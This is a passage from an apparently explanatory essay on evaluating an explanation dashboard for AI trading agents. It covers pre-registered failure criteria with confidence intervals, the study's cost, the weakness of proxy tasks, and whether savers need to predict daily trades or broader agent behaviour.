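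Researchers also have to decide in advance how to treat people who drop out. The FCA counted missing answers as wrong if the person had already seen an explanation, so that an explanation format could not look better because confused people had left. That rule makes sense within a session, but people have many reasons for not returning a month later, so researchers should report the results with and without the rule.

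### What would count as failure

A developer who decides what counts as success after seeing the results can nearly always find some sign of it. For example, they might cite an increase in users' trust when users' predictions didn't improve. Researchers should therefore publish their definition of failure before they recruit participants.

Statistics can't supply that definition. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate would be worrying for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome and miraculous for one who operates on spines. As they put it, "Metrics come from policy." For a product that handles people's savings, reasonable rules might be that the dashboard fails if any of these is true:

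- It improves goal identification by less than ten points over the empty explanation.
- People who use it catch fewer faulty agents than people who see only the track record.
- It could plausibly make people accept ten points more unsound advice than the track record does.
- After the market changes, people predict the agent no better than by always naming its commonest action.

The first rule needs a margin of error. With 163 people per group, the interval around the measured benefit would extend about six points either way. A measured benefit of two points would give a range from −4 to 8, and the dashboard would fail. A measured benefit of six points would give a range from 0 to 12, which would be inconclusive, and the researchers would have to report that or recruit more people. Shymanski and colleagues used a similar approach, equivalence testing, to show that empty explanations and no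 explanation led to nearly the same performance, rather than only reporting that they had found no difference.

The third rule counts uncertainty against the dashboard because a broker can delay release until it has better evidence, but savers can't get back the money they lose. For example, if acceptance of unsound advice rose by five points, the range would run from about −1 to 11, and the dashboard would fail even though the increase might be due to chance. The fault rule is a minimum and could be stricter.

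None of the rules includes ratings. A dashboard that fails should count as a failure even if its ratings are high, but low ratings are a good reason to redesign a dashboard that passes.

### Is it worth the cost?

Each participant answers about 120 questions over two sittings, plus 40 more a month later. Towers and colleagues paid people £5 for a survey with 16 goal questions. At the same rate per question, payments for this test would total about £30,000 before bonuses. Training the agents and building the simulated market would probably cost more. A broker with millions of customers could afford this, but it would be a lot of money for a doctoral student.

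Starting with a small study can catch the worst problems. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that 10 to 12 representative people are enough to study closely how users think a system works. Asking a dozen savers to explain each chart aloud would quickly show whether they read a score of 0.2 as a probability, but it could not show that the dashboard works. Developers should also measure the explanation's fidelity first, because there is little point in testing 652 people on a tree that rarely matches the agent.

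### Are the tasks too artificial?

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues, in Shymanski and colleagues' summary, that neither users' ratings of a system nor their ability to predict it is a good guide to how well they make decisions with it. A saver might learn to predict an agent's trades and still lose money by following it in a market crash. The design therefore includes decisions with money at stake, and two of the four rules for failure concern faults and bad advice.

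Even so, people have less at stake when they play for a small bonus from a researcher than when they invest their pensions. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowdworkers, and that nearly half used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. A broker could go further by randomly assigning the real dashboard and the track record to new customers and recording which trades they confirm. It would be unethical to plant faults in accounts that hold people's savings, so that part of the test would have to stay in practice accounts.

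How easily prospective users adopt a trading agent would be a poor measure of whether they understand it, though Hoffman and colleagues suggest that ease of adoption may be the most powerful and direct evaluation of a system. People who trust a bad agent too much also adopt it readily, and a broker that earns money when they trade has no reason to find out why they adopted it.

### Does a user need to predict trades at all?

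People who own an investment fund need to know how much they could lose, in what conditions the fund does badly and when to take their money out. Most couldn't name the manager's next purchase, and few would call that a problem. A saver could reasonably want to know the same three things about a trading agent. On this view, a test that requires users to make 20 daily predictions sets a standard they don't need to meet, and a good dashboard might fail it.

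Users don't need to understand most daily trades, because whether the agent buys on Tuesday or Wednesday rarely matters to someone saving for ten years. But they need some idea of how the agent normally behaves to notice when it behaves strangely. If it keeps buying during a long decline, a saver who expected it to move into cash will be alarmed, but a saver with no expectations will see nothing unusual in another confirmed trade.

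Asking for broader predictions would address most of the objection. The researchers could ask people how much of the money the agent will have in shares after a month of falling prices, or in how many of 100 similar markets it would lose more than a tenth of the account. They could check the answers against the simulated market, and savers can use predictions like these. Daily predictions would still help developers find which part of a dashboard people misread, but only the broader ones should decide whether the dashboard passes.
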